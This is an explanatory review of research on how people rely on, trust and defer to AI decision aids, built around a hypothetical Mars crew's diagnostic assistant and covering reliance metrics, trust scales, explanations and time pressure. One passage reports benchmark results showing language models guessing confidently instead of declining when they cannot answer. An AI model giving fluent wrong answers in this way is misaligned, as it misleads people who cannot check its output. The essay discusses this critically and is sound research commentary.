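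They propose comparing the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They set the score to beat at the higher of the scores the human and the AI get alone, which here is 90%. Suppose first that the readings always reveal who is right. The ideal reasoner would adopt the assistant's answer in the 27 of 34 disagreements where it is right, and score 97%. If she had to adopt it 29 times, as the crew member did, she would also take two wrong answers and score 95%. So the crew member loses two points by relying on the assistant slightly too often, and six more by failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

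Now suppose the readings contain no clue. The best policy is then to accept the assistant's answer in all 34 disagreements, and a crew member who accepts only 29 relies on it too little by Guo and colleagues' definition. The same 100 decisions count as over-reliance or under-reliance depending on what she could have learned from the readings. A log of her answers doesn't contain that information, so researchers would have to work it out separately.

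### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate these two problems. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell correct advice from wrong advice, from response bias, which is how readily they accept advice of either kind. Someone who accepts every recommendation and someone who rejects them all have opposite biases, but neither shows any sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people supervising AI, and Berger and colleagues built on that approach.

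The calculation starts from two rates. The hit rate is how often the person follows correct advice that contradicts her, 24/27 for the crew member. The false-alarm rate is how often she follows wrong advice, 5/7. Converting each rate to a position on a bell curve gives 1.22 and 0.57. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the first position minus the second, about 0.65, where 0 would mean that she can't tell good advice from bad. Response bias, written *c*, is minus half their sum, about −0.89, and the negative sign means that she leans towards accepting advice. A single decision can change these figures considerably. If she had adopted one more of the seven wrong answers, her sensitivity would have fallen to about 0.15.

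Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person, so her bias is defensible. Her low sensitivity is the more serious problem, because changing how readily she accepts advice won't fix it.

The distinction changes how one reads the hotel experiment. Participants who got plain advice barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, following the former 30% of the time and the latter 28%. They kept most of their answers, right or wrong, which explains the relative self-reliance of 72% that Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants followed correct advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31%, so that group was probably somewhat more discerning.

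Benk and Miller (2026) applied the theory to the task itself in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, so a hit meant finding a real theme. Some had no AI, some got AI recommendations (correct 70% of the time) with or without further help, and some could explore the evidence with an AI that made no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people with no AI.

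The researchers call this a hidden bias, and accuracy scores miss it. It is unclear whether the bias did harm, because people without AI were very cautious and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. A lower threshold would be dangerous in a forensic lab, where it means accusing more innocent people, but it might be welcome when checking for a cabin leak. The paper also reports that experts were as susceptible as novices, but this overstates the finding because its participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about such puzzles.

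### Several meanings of over-reliance

Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behavior, and appropriate reliance is behavior that matches the quality of the advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers often confuse the three, for instance by using "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably or by treating a trust questionnaire as evidence of what people do. They don't count how many papers make these mistakes, but they show how little researchers agree on what to measure. Of the 22 experiments they examined, 16 reported accuracy, 13 an over-reliance score, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight the switch fraction. Ten judged reliance only by whether the final answer was right given the advice, ten also considered the first answer, and two classified how the technology's influence helped or harmed.

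The choice makes an enormous difference. The crew member's over-reliance could be any of these:

- 5%, if researchers divide her five harmful switches by all 100 decisions, as Rosbach and colleagues did when they counted automation bias among pathologists
- 15%, if they divide by the 34 disagreements, which is the formula in the review's appendix
- 71%, if they divide by the seven cases in which she was right and the assistant wrong
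- 80%, if they ignore her first answers and count every wrong recommendation that matches her final answer, including the three errors she would have made anyway

A headline figure for how often people over-rely on AI, whether 5% or 80%, therefore can't be interpreted without its denominator. Published formulas can also contain errors. The same appendix gives the formula for weight of advice with the numerator and denominator swapped, which would turn the commander's 0.75 into 1.33.

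The wider literature is probably more muddled than these 22 experiments, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and so selected researchers who took some care over the distinction. Like most of the experiments described earlier, 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or online workers.

### Why effects may change with experience

All the measures described so far treat a person's 50th decision with an assistant like the first. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or lingered after the help stopped. An AI tool did the search and first reading, and one researcher corrected its results, so the count may be slightly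 off. The trials were also typically short, with a median of 28 decisions per person, whereas a Mars crew might use an assistant for three years.

With experience, people may check less after months of good advice, tire of false alarms and start ignoring the assistant, or learn where it tends to fail and become better at using it. To tell these possibilities apart, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given moment. As an invented example, suppose that six months into a mission, crews who never had an assistant diagnose 70% of faults correctly. Crews who get one for the first time that day score 88%, and crews who have had one throughout score 84%. Crews who have had one throughout but lose it that day score 62%.

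The *immediate effect* is the benefit of first-time help, here 18 points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term and first-time users, here a loss of 4 points. Together they make up the *global effect* of 14 points, the only one most trials are designed to measure. The *skilling effect* compares crews who lost their assistant with those who never had one, and here it is a loss of 8 points. Reporting only the 14-point gain would miss both the decline with use and the drop in unaided skill that Anderson fears for crews on long missions.

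In 46 of the 274 trials, the design also distorts the result, because each person worked through aided and unaided cases in random order. This is efficient if each decision is independent of the others, but a person's unaided decisions may already reflect habits picked up from the aided ones, and no participant gets the continuous exposure that a real user does. In the mathematical models Wang and Baiocchi use, this mixing can make the measured benefit too small or too large, depending on how people adapt.

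One of those models describes growing automation bias, in which people increasingly agree with the algorithm, whether it is right or wrong. In that model, average accuracy rises as long as the algorithm is right more than half the time. The crew member's 89% is a small-scale example of the same phenomenon. A trial could therefore record steadily improving performance while participants were giving up checking the algorithm's answers.

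They propose staggering the experiment, so that some people always have the assistant, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different points. But in their simulations of automation bias, the staggered design needed about 175 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the mixed one when exposure had a strong influence, and more than 3,600 when the influence was weak. No space agency can put that many people through a simulated Mars mission. Researchers can run such trials with hospital staff or online workers, but they then have to argue that astronauts would adapt in the same way.

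### What a questionnaire on felt autonomy adds

Logs of decisions leave out how the person experienced them. Two commanders may both accept 29 of 34 corrections, one gladly and the other because she feels the software has cornered her. A questionnaire can pick up that difference by asking, for example, how free they felt to choose another repair. The answer matters for its own sake on a mission that lasts years, and it may reveal pressure before anyone's decisions change. (Measures of the sense of agency, which concern whether people experience an action as their own, address a related but separate question.)

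Self-reports are a weak measure of an assistant's influence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. The questionnaire asked about reliance, not autonomy, but autonomy is vaguer, and there is little reason to expect people to judge it more accurately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites two studies in which people's opinions of an AI did not match their behavior. In one, trust stayed level while reliance rose. In the other, radiologists rated identical advice less favorably when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. The paper's own experiment therefore separately measures people's opinion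 of the AI, whether they noticed its influence, and how their decisions changed.

The crew member in the worked case might truthfully report that she felt free throughout. The assistant agreed with her 66 times, and it was right most of the times she deferred to it. She would not learn that she had abandoned five correct diagnoses unless someone showed them to her in the log afterwards.

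## When trust leads to deference

A crew member who never learns that she abandoned five correct diagnoses has no reason to trust the assistant less. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Trust is only one cause of reliance. A commander may trust the assistant but have no time to use it, or distrust it but follow it because she has no other plan. Lee and See also cite research in which people reported preferring automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

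Trust leads to deference when people accept an assistant's advice instead of checking it. The harm depends on how closely their trust matches the assistant's reliability, and on whether its mistakes can still lower that trust.

### Where trust comes from

Lee and See sort the information people base trust on into three kinds: what a system has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Operators of a new system often know only its purpose. In one experiment with a simulated industrial plant, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with something like faith in it, and only later judged how dependable and predictable it was. A Mars crew would probably start the same way, with thorough briefings on the assistant and very few real emergencies to judge it by.

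A system's reputation can outweigh people's experience with it. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings, but in another experiment, a rumor that false alarms were rarer than they actually were counteracted this delay. The wording of advice also affects its appeal. Dominant people tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this," while submissive people preferred gentler wording, although neither style is evidence of accuracy.

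People also weigh their experience unevenly. Trust depends heavily on a system's worst behavior, and a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage it more than a large but constant error. Early unreliability lowers trust even after the system improves. (Beck and colleagues found no such effect from the first three figures their online workers saw, though that was a much shorter acquaintance.)

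Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the function and the moment. Suppose 70% of faults are fan failures, which the assistant diagnoses correctly 95% of the time, and the rest are sensor faults, which it diagnoses correctly only 60% of the time. A commander who expects it to be right about 85% of the time is well calibrated over the whole mission, but she will trust it far too much when a sensor fails.

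Operators can trust some parts of a system and not others. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, they lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. An assistant that presents every diagnosis on the same screen and in the same tone makes this harder, because users get no sign of which subjects it handles poorly.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

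How much people rely on a system also depends on how much they trust themselves. In experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, operators of a simulated plant could run it by hand or switch to automatic control. They tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own ability, and to keep manual control when they trusted themselves more. A statistical model of how trust and self-confidence changed over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in their reliance.

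A commander may therefore start deferring to the assistant even though it hasn't improved. Two botched repairs or six months without practice could lower her confidence in herself enough for this to happen. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill. Lee and See describe a study in which researchers based automation on the participants' own behavior, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in themselves.

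Someone who decides whether to defer by comparing her overall trust in the assistant with her overall confidence in herself will make the same choice every time. In the worked case of 100 faults, only the crew member had the right diagnosis for seven. To keep those seven, she would have needed to be more confident when she had felt the air moving herself and less confident when she was guessing.

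### How errors stay hidden

Trust can also sustain itself. A commander who trusts the assistant checks it less often, so she catches fewer of its errors and goes on trusting it. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice a malfunction in its automated navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground.

Some errors would never come to light. Suppose the assistant blames the fan when the cause is a blocked duct. The crew take the scrubber apart, dislodge the blockage without noticing and fit a new fan. The carbon dioxide level falls, and everyone remembers the wrong diagnosis as a success.

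The experiments that Lee and See review support the link between workload and missed errors. People who only had to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, but people who also had other tasks and whose automation rarely failed missed many more. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent failures.

Checking less can be reasonable, since checking takes time and a reliable assistant needs less of it, but it is a mistake to count unchecked diagnoses as correct. If five of the assistant's 50 diagnoses are wrong and the commander checks ten, she will find about one error. One in ten is a fair estimate of the assistant's error rate. But if she counts the 40 unchecked diagnoses as correct, she will believe the assistant is wrong only 2% of the time.

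A trusting temperament doesn't necessarily start this cycle. In one study, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, but say this needs testing.

### When distrust makes people reject good advice

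Distrust can also reinforce itself, because people don't use a system they distrust and so can't find out that it has improved. A small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand, after which their opinions differ even more. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost whatever benefit the controllers offered.

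After an error, it should be easier to regain trust in an assistant that only gives advice than in one that takes control. The commander can ignore its diagnosis, repair the duct and then see whether the diagnosis was right, whereas an operator who has switched off an automatic pump controller learns nothing more about it. But the commander has to go back and check the advice she rejected, and in an emergency the damage may happen before she does. If she dismisses a correct diagnosis because of last week's false alarm, the crew keep breathing bad air while she investigates.

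### Measuring trust with the Jian scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To write the statements, the researchers had students rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and had others compare 30 of the words in pairs. They then turned clusters of similar words into statements, such as "The system is reliable", which represents a cluster that also contained "friendship" and "love".

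Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database point out in *Trust in Automation* (2025) that Jian and colleagues never explained how they turned words into the statements on their trust scale, and may never have tested those statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal and asked for experiments on whether scores and reliance would fall together as a system got worse, but many others simply adopted it. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019), Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered, and evidence that it skews answers toward trust.

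The scale seems to measure an attitude. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people. Participants read about an AI application and gave it a higher trust score if it performed well or acted with integrity. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to follow the system, but nobody had to follow or reject real advice. In an experiment described earlier, people's reports of their own reliance also only weakly predicted their behavior. Trust scores, including those for the spacecraft assistant Daphne-AT, therefore can't replace a record of what users did.

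Researchers disagree about whether distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it was, but when Scharowski and Perrig tested Jian's questionnaire on 1,485 people, trust and distrust behaved as two separate factors. This makes a middling score hard to interpret. A commander with no opinion of the assistant could get the same average as one who is both confident in it and wary of it, although the wary one is probably more likely to check its advice.

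### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Designers often add explanations to help people judge advice. When the assistant displays "failed fan", it might add that the motor has drawn no current for an hour, or that the readings resemble those from earlier fan failures. The commander can check the current against the power record in seconds. She can't test the resemblance, though it may be real, so that explanation can only make the diagnosis more convincing.

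An explanation is most likely to help someone reject wrong advice if checking it takes less work than solving the problem, and if wrong advice would come with an explanation that fails the check. Many explanations meet neither condition. Raees and Papangelis list two common kinds in their review, showing similar examples and showing which inputs mattered most, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They also note repeated reports of explanations increasing over-reliance. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment probably did help people a little.

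An AI's advice and its explanation can fail separately. A careful commander may reject a correct diagnosis because its explanation is garbled, and a wrong diagnosis may come with a plausible explanation. If she already suspected the fault the AI names, she may not read the explanation closely, because people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) deliberately separated decisions from reasons. The study recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the replies to someone who values caring for others above achievement and must choose between going to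 a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The last column gives the results for all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

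Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if it appeals to values they hold. A simpler explanation is that participants chose advisers purely by what they recommended. Two of the advisers always recommended the same option, and only the reasons-only adviser recommended the other one. If participants went by the recommendation alone, and 40% of choices favored that other option, the two advisers who agreed would get about 30% each, which is almost exactly the result. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may actually have preferred to stay home. When two advisers recommended the same decision, sharing the participant's reasons made no detectable difference.

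The second half of the study is more informative about deference. Participants considered new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology, and could refuse to use any adviser. They refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. They refused in 27% of cases when it would draft messages, though these involved different situations. The preference for the reasons-only adviser also disappeared, with a shift of 12.9 percentage points toward the adviser that shared both its decision and its reasons. People are evidently warier of handing over an action than of asking for advice. But the tasks were hypothetical and had no right answers, so the study can't show whether shared reasons make people accept wrong advice.

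### A theory of too much explanation

Explanations take effort to read, and a commander with an alarm sounding has little to spare. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, built a mathematical theory on this idea. They use "autonomy" to mean a person's sense of control over decisions, which is felt autonomy. In their model it fluctuates at random around a trend that depends on *I*, the amount of information the AI provides:

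trend = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

With little information, a person's sense of control grows. Above an information level of about *I* = 1.5, it declines because the explanations demand more working memory than the person has available. Once the sense of control falls below a threshold, the person disengages.

The theory yields five predictions. Under heavy explanation, average felt autonomy should decline exponentially, and differences between people should widen over time. People should disengage sooner when given more information, after about 25 minutes if the amount is high. Those with more working memory should last longer. The logarithm of felt autonomy should follow a bell curve.

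Margondai and Mouloua report that simulations confirmed all five predictions, but they generated the simulated people from the same equations. The agreement therefore tests their mathematics and provides no evidence about real users. The numbers also need care because, with no information, their formula gives an average autonomy of about 2.7 after ten time units, but their table lists 1.27. An experiment on the first four predictions was under way when they wrote.

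Their proposed measures would also make it hard to test the theory's relevance to decision autonomy. They would count accepting fewer of the AI's recommendations as a sign of disengagement, yet a commander who starts rejecting bad diagnoses is using her own judgment. Similarly, withholding information from overloaded users, as the theory advises, might reduce her strain but could also remove the one reading that would have exposed the error.

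### Why a fluent answer is a poor guide

When the commander can't check an answer, she may judge it by how it sounds. Today's language models write clear, assured prose whether or not their answers are right, and some seldom decline to answer when they can't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

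Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in one set of results from Artificial Analysis, answering 67% of the questions correctly. Its overall score was 43, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and left 9% unanswered. It would then have guessed on roughly 73% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

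How often an assistant guesses greatly affects how reliable its answers are. Suppose the commander's assistant has the same record, with 24 wrong answers among 91. Any answer she sees then has about a 74% chance of being right. If another assistant knew just as much but guessed on only 12% of the 33 questions it couldn't answer correctly, it would give about four wrong answers among 71, and the chance would be 94%. She couldn't tell from the wording of an answer which assistant she had.

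Greater knowledge does not guarantee less guessing, either. In the same results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The test covers factual knowledge, so its rates may not apply to an assistant that diagnoses faults from live readings. An agency would have to measure how often its own assistant guesses when diagnosing the faults it is likely to face.

### Whether deference can be an exercise of autonomy

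Few people would say that a patient loses her autonomy by letting a surgeon choose where to cut. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposes the normal justification thesis, which holds that the usual way to justify such deference to an authority is to show that people will probably act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by weighing those reasons themselves.

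The commander already has a reason to lower the carbon dioxide level. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, following it is more likely to achieve this than trusting her own judgment. Raz also argues that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than count as one more reason to weigh. The worked case illustrates why, since the crew member sometimes overruled the assistant and did slightly worse than if she had always followed it.

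On this view, deciding whom to follow is itself a judgment. A commander who studies the assistant's record before launch, decides to follow it on fan failures and stays alert for signs of a different fault has exercised her autonomy in advance. Raz wrote mainly about authorities such as governments, whose directives create duties. The assistant only recommends, but his argument still applies because the commander has to decide whether the assistant's conclusion should replace hers. Raz later made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A broken scrubber is hardly one of them, though a choice about which risks to take with a sick crewmate's life might be.

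The argument is weaker for a crew who can't judge the assistant's reliability. If it is right 90% of the time, they would still do better by following it, but only by luck, because they would have followed an assistant that was right half the time just as readily. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Similarly, a crew could have grounds to trust the assistant because they trust the engineers who tested it. This works for the faults the engineers tested, but the test record is least informative about faults that nobody foresaw, which are the ones a crew far from Earth will most need help with.

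A crew who can't work without the assistant raise a different problem. The thesis compares the assistant with the crew's unaided judgment, so the case for following the assistant gets stronger as their skills decline. If their accuracy without help falls from 70% to 62% during the mission, the assistant's lead grows from 20 points to 28. Raz's account of autonomy, in the same book, requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. This crew would lack adequate options and might be losing the necessary mental abilities.

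The normal justification thesis can therefore establish that the commander should approve the repair, but not that she does so autonomously. To approve it autonomously, she would also need grounds for trusting the assistant with this kind of fault and a reasonable alternative. A crew with neither should probably still approve the repair, since otherwise they would have to guess while the air gets worse, but they would be acting on a judgment the engineers made before launch.

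## What time pressure and high stakes do to reliance

A commander whose air supply is running out may approve the assistant's first diagnosis because she has no time to investigate others, even if she knows the assistant's record and has several repairs to choose from. People tend to follow advice more often under deadlines, but hurrying also worsens their own judgment, which gives them better reason to take advice. Researchers have to account for that decline in judgment before they can call the increase deference.

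### Less time to check, less time to consult

Suppose the commander needs one minute to read the assistant's diagnosis and six minutes to test the fan herself. If she has twenty minutes, she can do both. If she has three, she can read the diagnosis but not test the fan, so she must either accept the diagnosis or follow her own hunch. If she has twenty seconds, she can't read it and will do whatever she has drilled, such as putting on a mask. Her reliance on the assistant may therefore rise as she has less time, then fall when she has too little time to read the diagnosis.

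Most experiments show people a short recommendation whether they ask for it or not, so consulting it takes almost no time. These experiments mainly measure how much less people check the recommendation under time pressure. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues instead let participants decide when to call on the automation while matching missiles to missions. Participants called on it significantly more often when time was short, although their general strategy did not change significantly.

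*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, by Rieger and Manzey, measured checking more directly. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image and had to move the mouse over each part to see it, so the study could record how much they inspected. They inspected less when rushed, and also when an automated aid advised them. Time pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they worked unaided, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. Even so, the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone.

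### Four kinds of pressure

Emergencies tend to combine several pressures, and studies often treat them as one. Time pressure means having less time than the task needs. Workload is how much a person has to do and attend to. Stress is the mental and physical response to a threat, and the stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do. A spacecraft commander planning next week's engine burn is under no time pressure, but an error could kill the crew. If she has ten seconds to dismiss a nuisance alarm, she is short of time but little is at stake.

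In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately, caught fewer of its errors and reported a higher workload. Showing them more about how the aid worked improved their decisions, but did not cancel the harm from the shorter deadline.

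The other experiment, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, made errors cost more money on some decisions than on others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but paid a penalty for doing so. When more money was at stake, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload.

Reported workload rose in both experiments, but people became worse at handling wrong advice in one and better in the other. An agency therefore could not tell whether a crew was deferring to the aid by asking only how hard-pressed they felt. In the second experiment, people who were shown more about the aid also checked its advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate.

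Stress may affect decisions mainly when people also face a deadline. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes a study in which 42 people made decisions under the kind of stress that comes before a job interview. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions until the researchers added time pressure. The study tested decision-making in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how people treat an assistant's advice.

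### Matching faces after 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 online participants on a task that passport officers do, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds each, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants gave a first answer and rated it as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

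The time limit applied only to looking at the photographs. Participants could think about the advice for as long as they liked, but they could not look at the faces again. The experiment therefore shows how people use advice after a short or long look at the evidence, which differs from deciding under a deadline.

The first-answer figures in the table are calculated from averages that Hua and colleagues report, and the last column is an estimate based on their results.

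| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers switched | Switches per disagreement with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | about 48% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | about 49% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | about 46% |

The aid helped most when viewing time was shortest. It raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points after a two-second look and by 12.2 after a ten-second look, a statistically significant difference. It also cut the accuracy gap between those two viewing times by more than half.

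Participants also switched answers significantly more often after two seconds than after ten, which Hua and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the aid. But they note that people had more opportunities to switch after two seconds, because their first answers were worse and so conflicted with an accurate aid more often. The last column adjusts for this by dividing the number of switches by the number of wrong first answers, which is about the number of disagreements because the aid was nearly always right. Participants switched in just under half of their disagreements at every speed. The estimates could be off by a few points, so deference may have risen slightly, but worse first answers account for most of the increase in switching.

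Participants' confidence in their first answer made a much larger difference to how often they switched than viewing time did. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched to the aid's answer on 30% of trials if the aid was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they had called it probable, the rates were 16% and 15.4%. When they had called it definite, the rate was 6.7% in both cases. These percentages include trials on which the person already agreed with the aid. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy, since definite first answers were right 73.9% of the time and guesses 57.1%. But participants couldn't tell from their confidence whether the aid was wrong about a particular pair, and they could no longer see the photographs to check.

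Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the aid's errors after a shorter look. They found no significant increase, but this is weak evidence against one, because the aid made only two errors at each speed and the results leaned in the predicted direction. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell from its initial level by 44.4% after a two-second look, 45.3% after five seconds and 31.1% after ten. These figures are roughly the share of correct first answers that participants gave up. Their earlier experiment, with an easier set of faces, also followed the predicted pattern, but the results were not statistically significant.

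Participants would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict from the aid, but they scored below 80% at every speed. As in the worked case of 100 faults, however, scoring higher that way would not help a border agency that employs people to catch the aid's errors.

### Seeing the advice before or after the evidence

Participants in the face-matching study always formed their own view before seeing the advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) tested whether that order matters. People screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, working alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before they inspected the bag in one experiment and afterwards in the other.

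When the advice came first, time pressure made people perform worse with or without an aid, but when the advice came afterwards, it harmed only people working alone. This fits the face-matching results, in which late advice made up for much of what people had missed in a hurry. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

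Rosbach and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical, but the results above concern performance, which can fall even when reliance doesn't change. Someone who follows the aid as often as before will still do worse if hurrying makes her own judgments worse.

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied on the AI somewhat more under time pressure. They judged half of the tissue images against a ten-second countdown. Their average reliance was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. When they worked alone, their errors were also larger with the countdown (15.3 percentage points, compared with 13.6), so giving the AI a little more weight was probably sensible.

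The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. Experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one on the AI's advice 19 times in 280 both with and without it. But in those cases their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each group and no significance test, the pattern is plausible but needs a larger study. They also note that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

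Whether extra reliance helps or harms depends on the quality of the aid. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people searching for targets in a simulated drone task relied more on an automated aid when they were rushed. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was less reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes related work in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and matched or beat its performance. The follow-up study found that this advantage had limits, and Rieger and Manzey found no such advantage.

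### Losing money and running out of time

Haduong and Smith compared a deadline with a financial loss in the same experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024, revised 2025). They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the task that Schemmer and colleagues had used. Participants answered, saw the AI's judgment and answered again. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

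Each participant worked under three conditions. In the baseline condition, they earned a bonus of $0.50 for every correct answer. In the payment condition, they also lost $0.80 for every wrong one. In the timed condition, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. A third read explanations that ChatGPT had written to justify the AI's verdict, though ChatGPT could have justified the opposite verdict just as easily.

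Haduong and Smith found that the deadline did more harm than the threat of losing money. They used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, relative AI reliance (taking correct advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice). Under the deadline, both measures fell in the two groups that received explanations, and the drops were statistically significant in the group given ChatGPT's explanations. The group without explanations also became less self-reliant but took correct advice about as often as before.

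Haduong and Smith say that people relied heavily on the AI because they were rushing, and one participant said they "just went with it" in the timed cases. That would explain why people abandoned more of their own correct answers, but not why those given explanations also accepted good advice less often. The deadline seems to have made these participants worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more compliant. The paper's statistical model provides clearer evidence for the drop in self-reliance than for any change in how often people took correct advice.

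Participants took about 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit, compared with about 30 seconds when there was no limit. A visible countdown can therefore make people hurry more than the deadline requires, so adding one to an alarm screen might cause some of the rushing it is meant to help people manage.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they were hardly any more accurate. Their relative self-reliance fell by 6% without explanations and by 8% with explanations from ChatGPT. In the vehicle experiment, higher stakes did help people reject wrong advice, most likely because they had a calculator. People judging hotel reviews are right only about 55% of the time on their own, so the extra care gave them little new evidence. High stakes may make the commander examine the diagnosis more carefully, but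 this will help only if she has something to check it against.

Haduong and Smith also tried to predict who would follow the AI. Two tests of willingness to take risks contradicted each other, and neither predicted how participants used the AI's advice. Trust in this particular AI predicted how they used it, but trust in AI generally did not.

### Following a robot out of a building

Participants in these experiments could lose a little money at most. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tried to create a sense of danger. Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary task and saw how well it performed. Artificial smoke and a fire alarm then created a mock emergency, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions. All 26 participants followed them, although half had just seen the robot perform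 poorly.

R&D World reports on a larger total of 42 participants, of whom 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left through the marked emergency exit.

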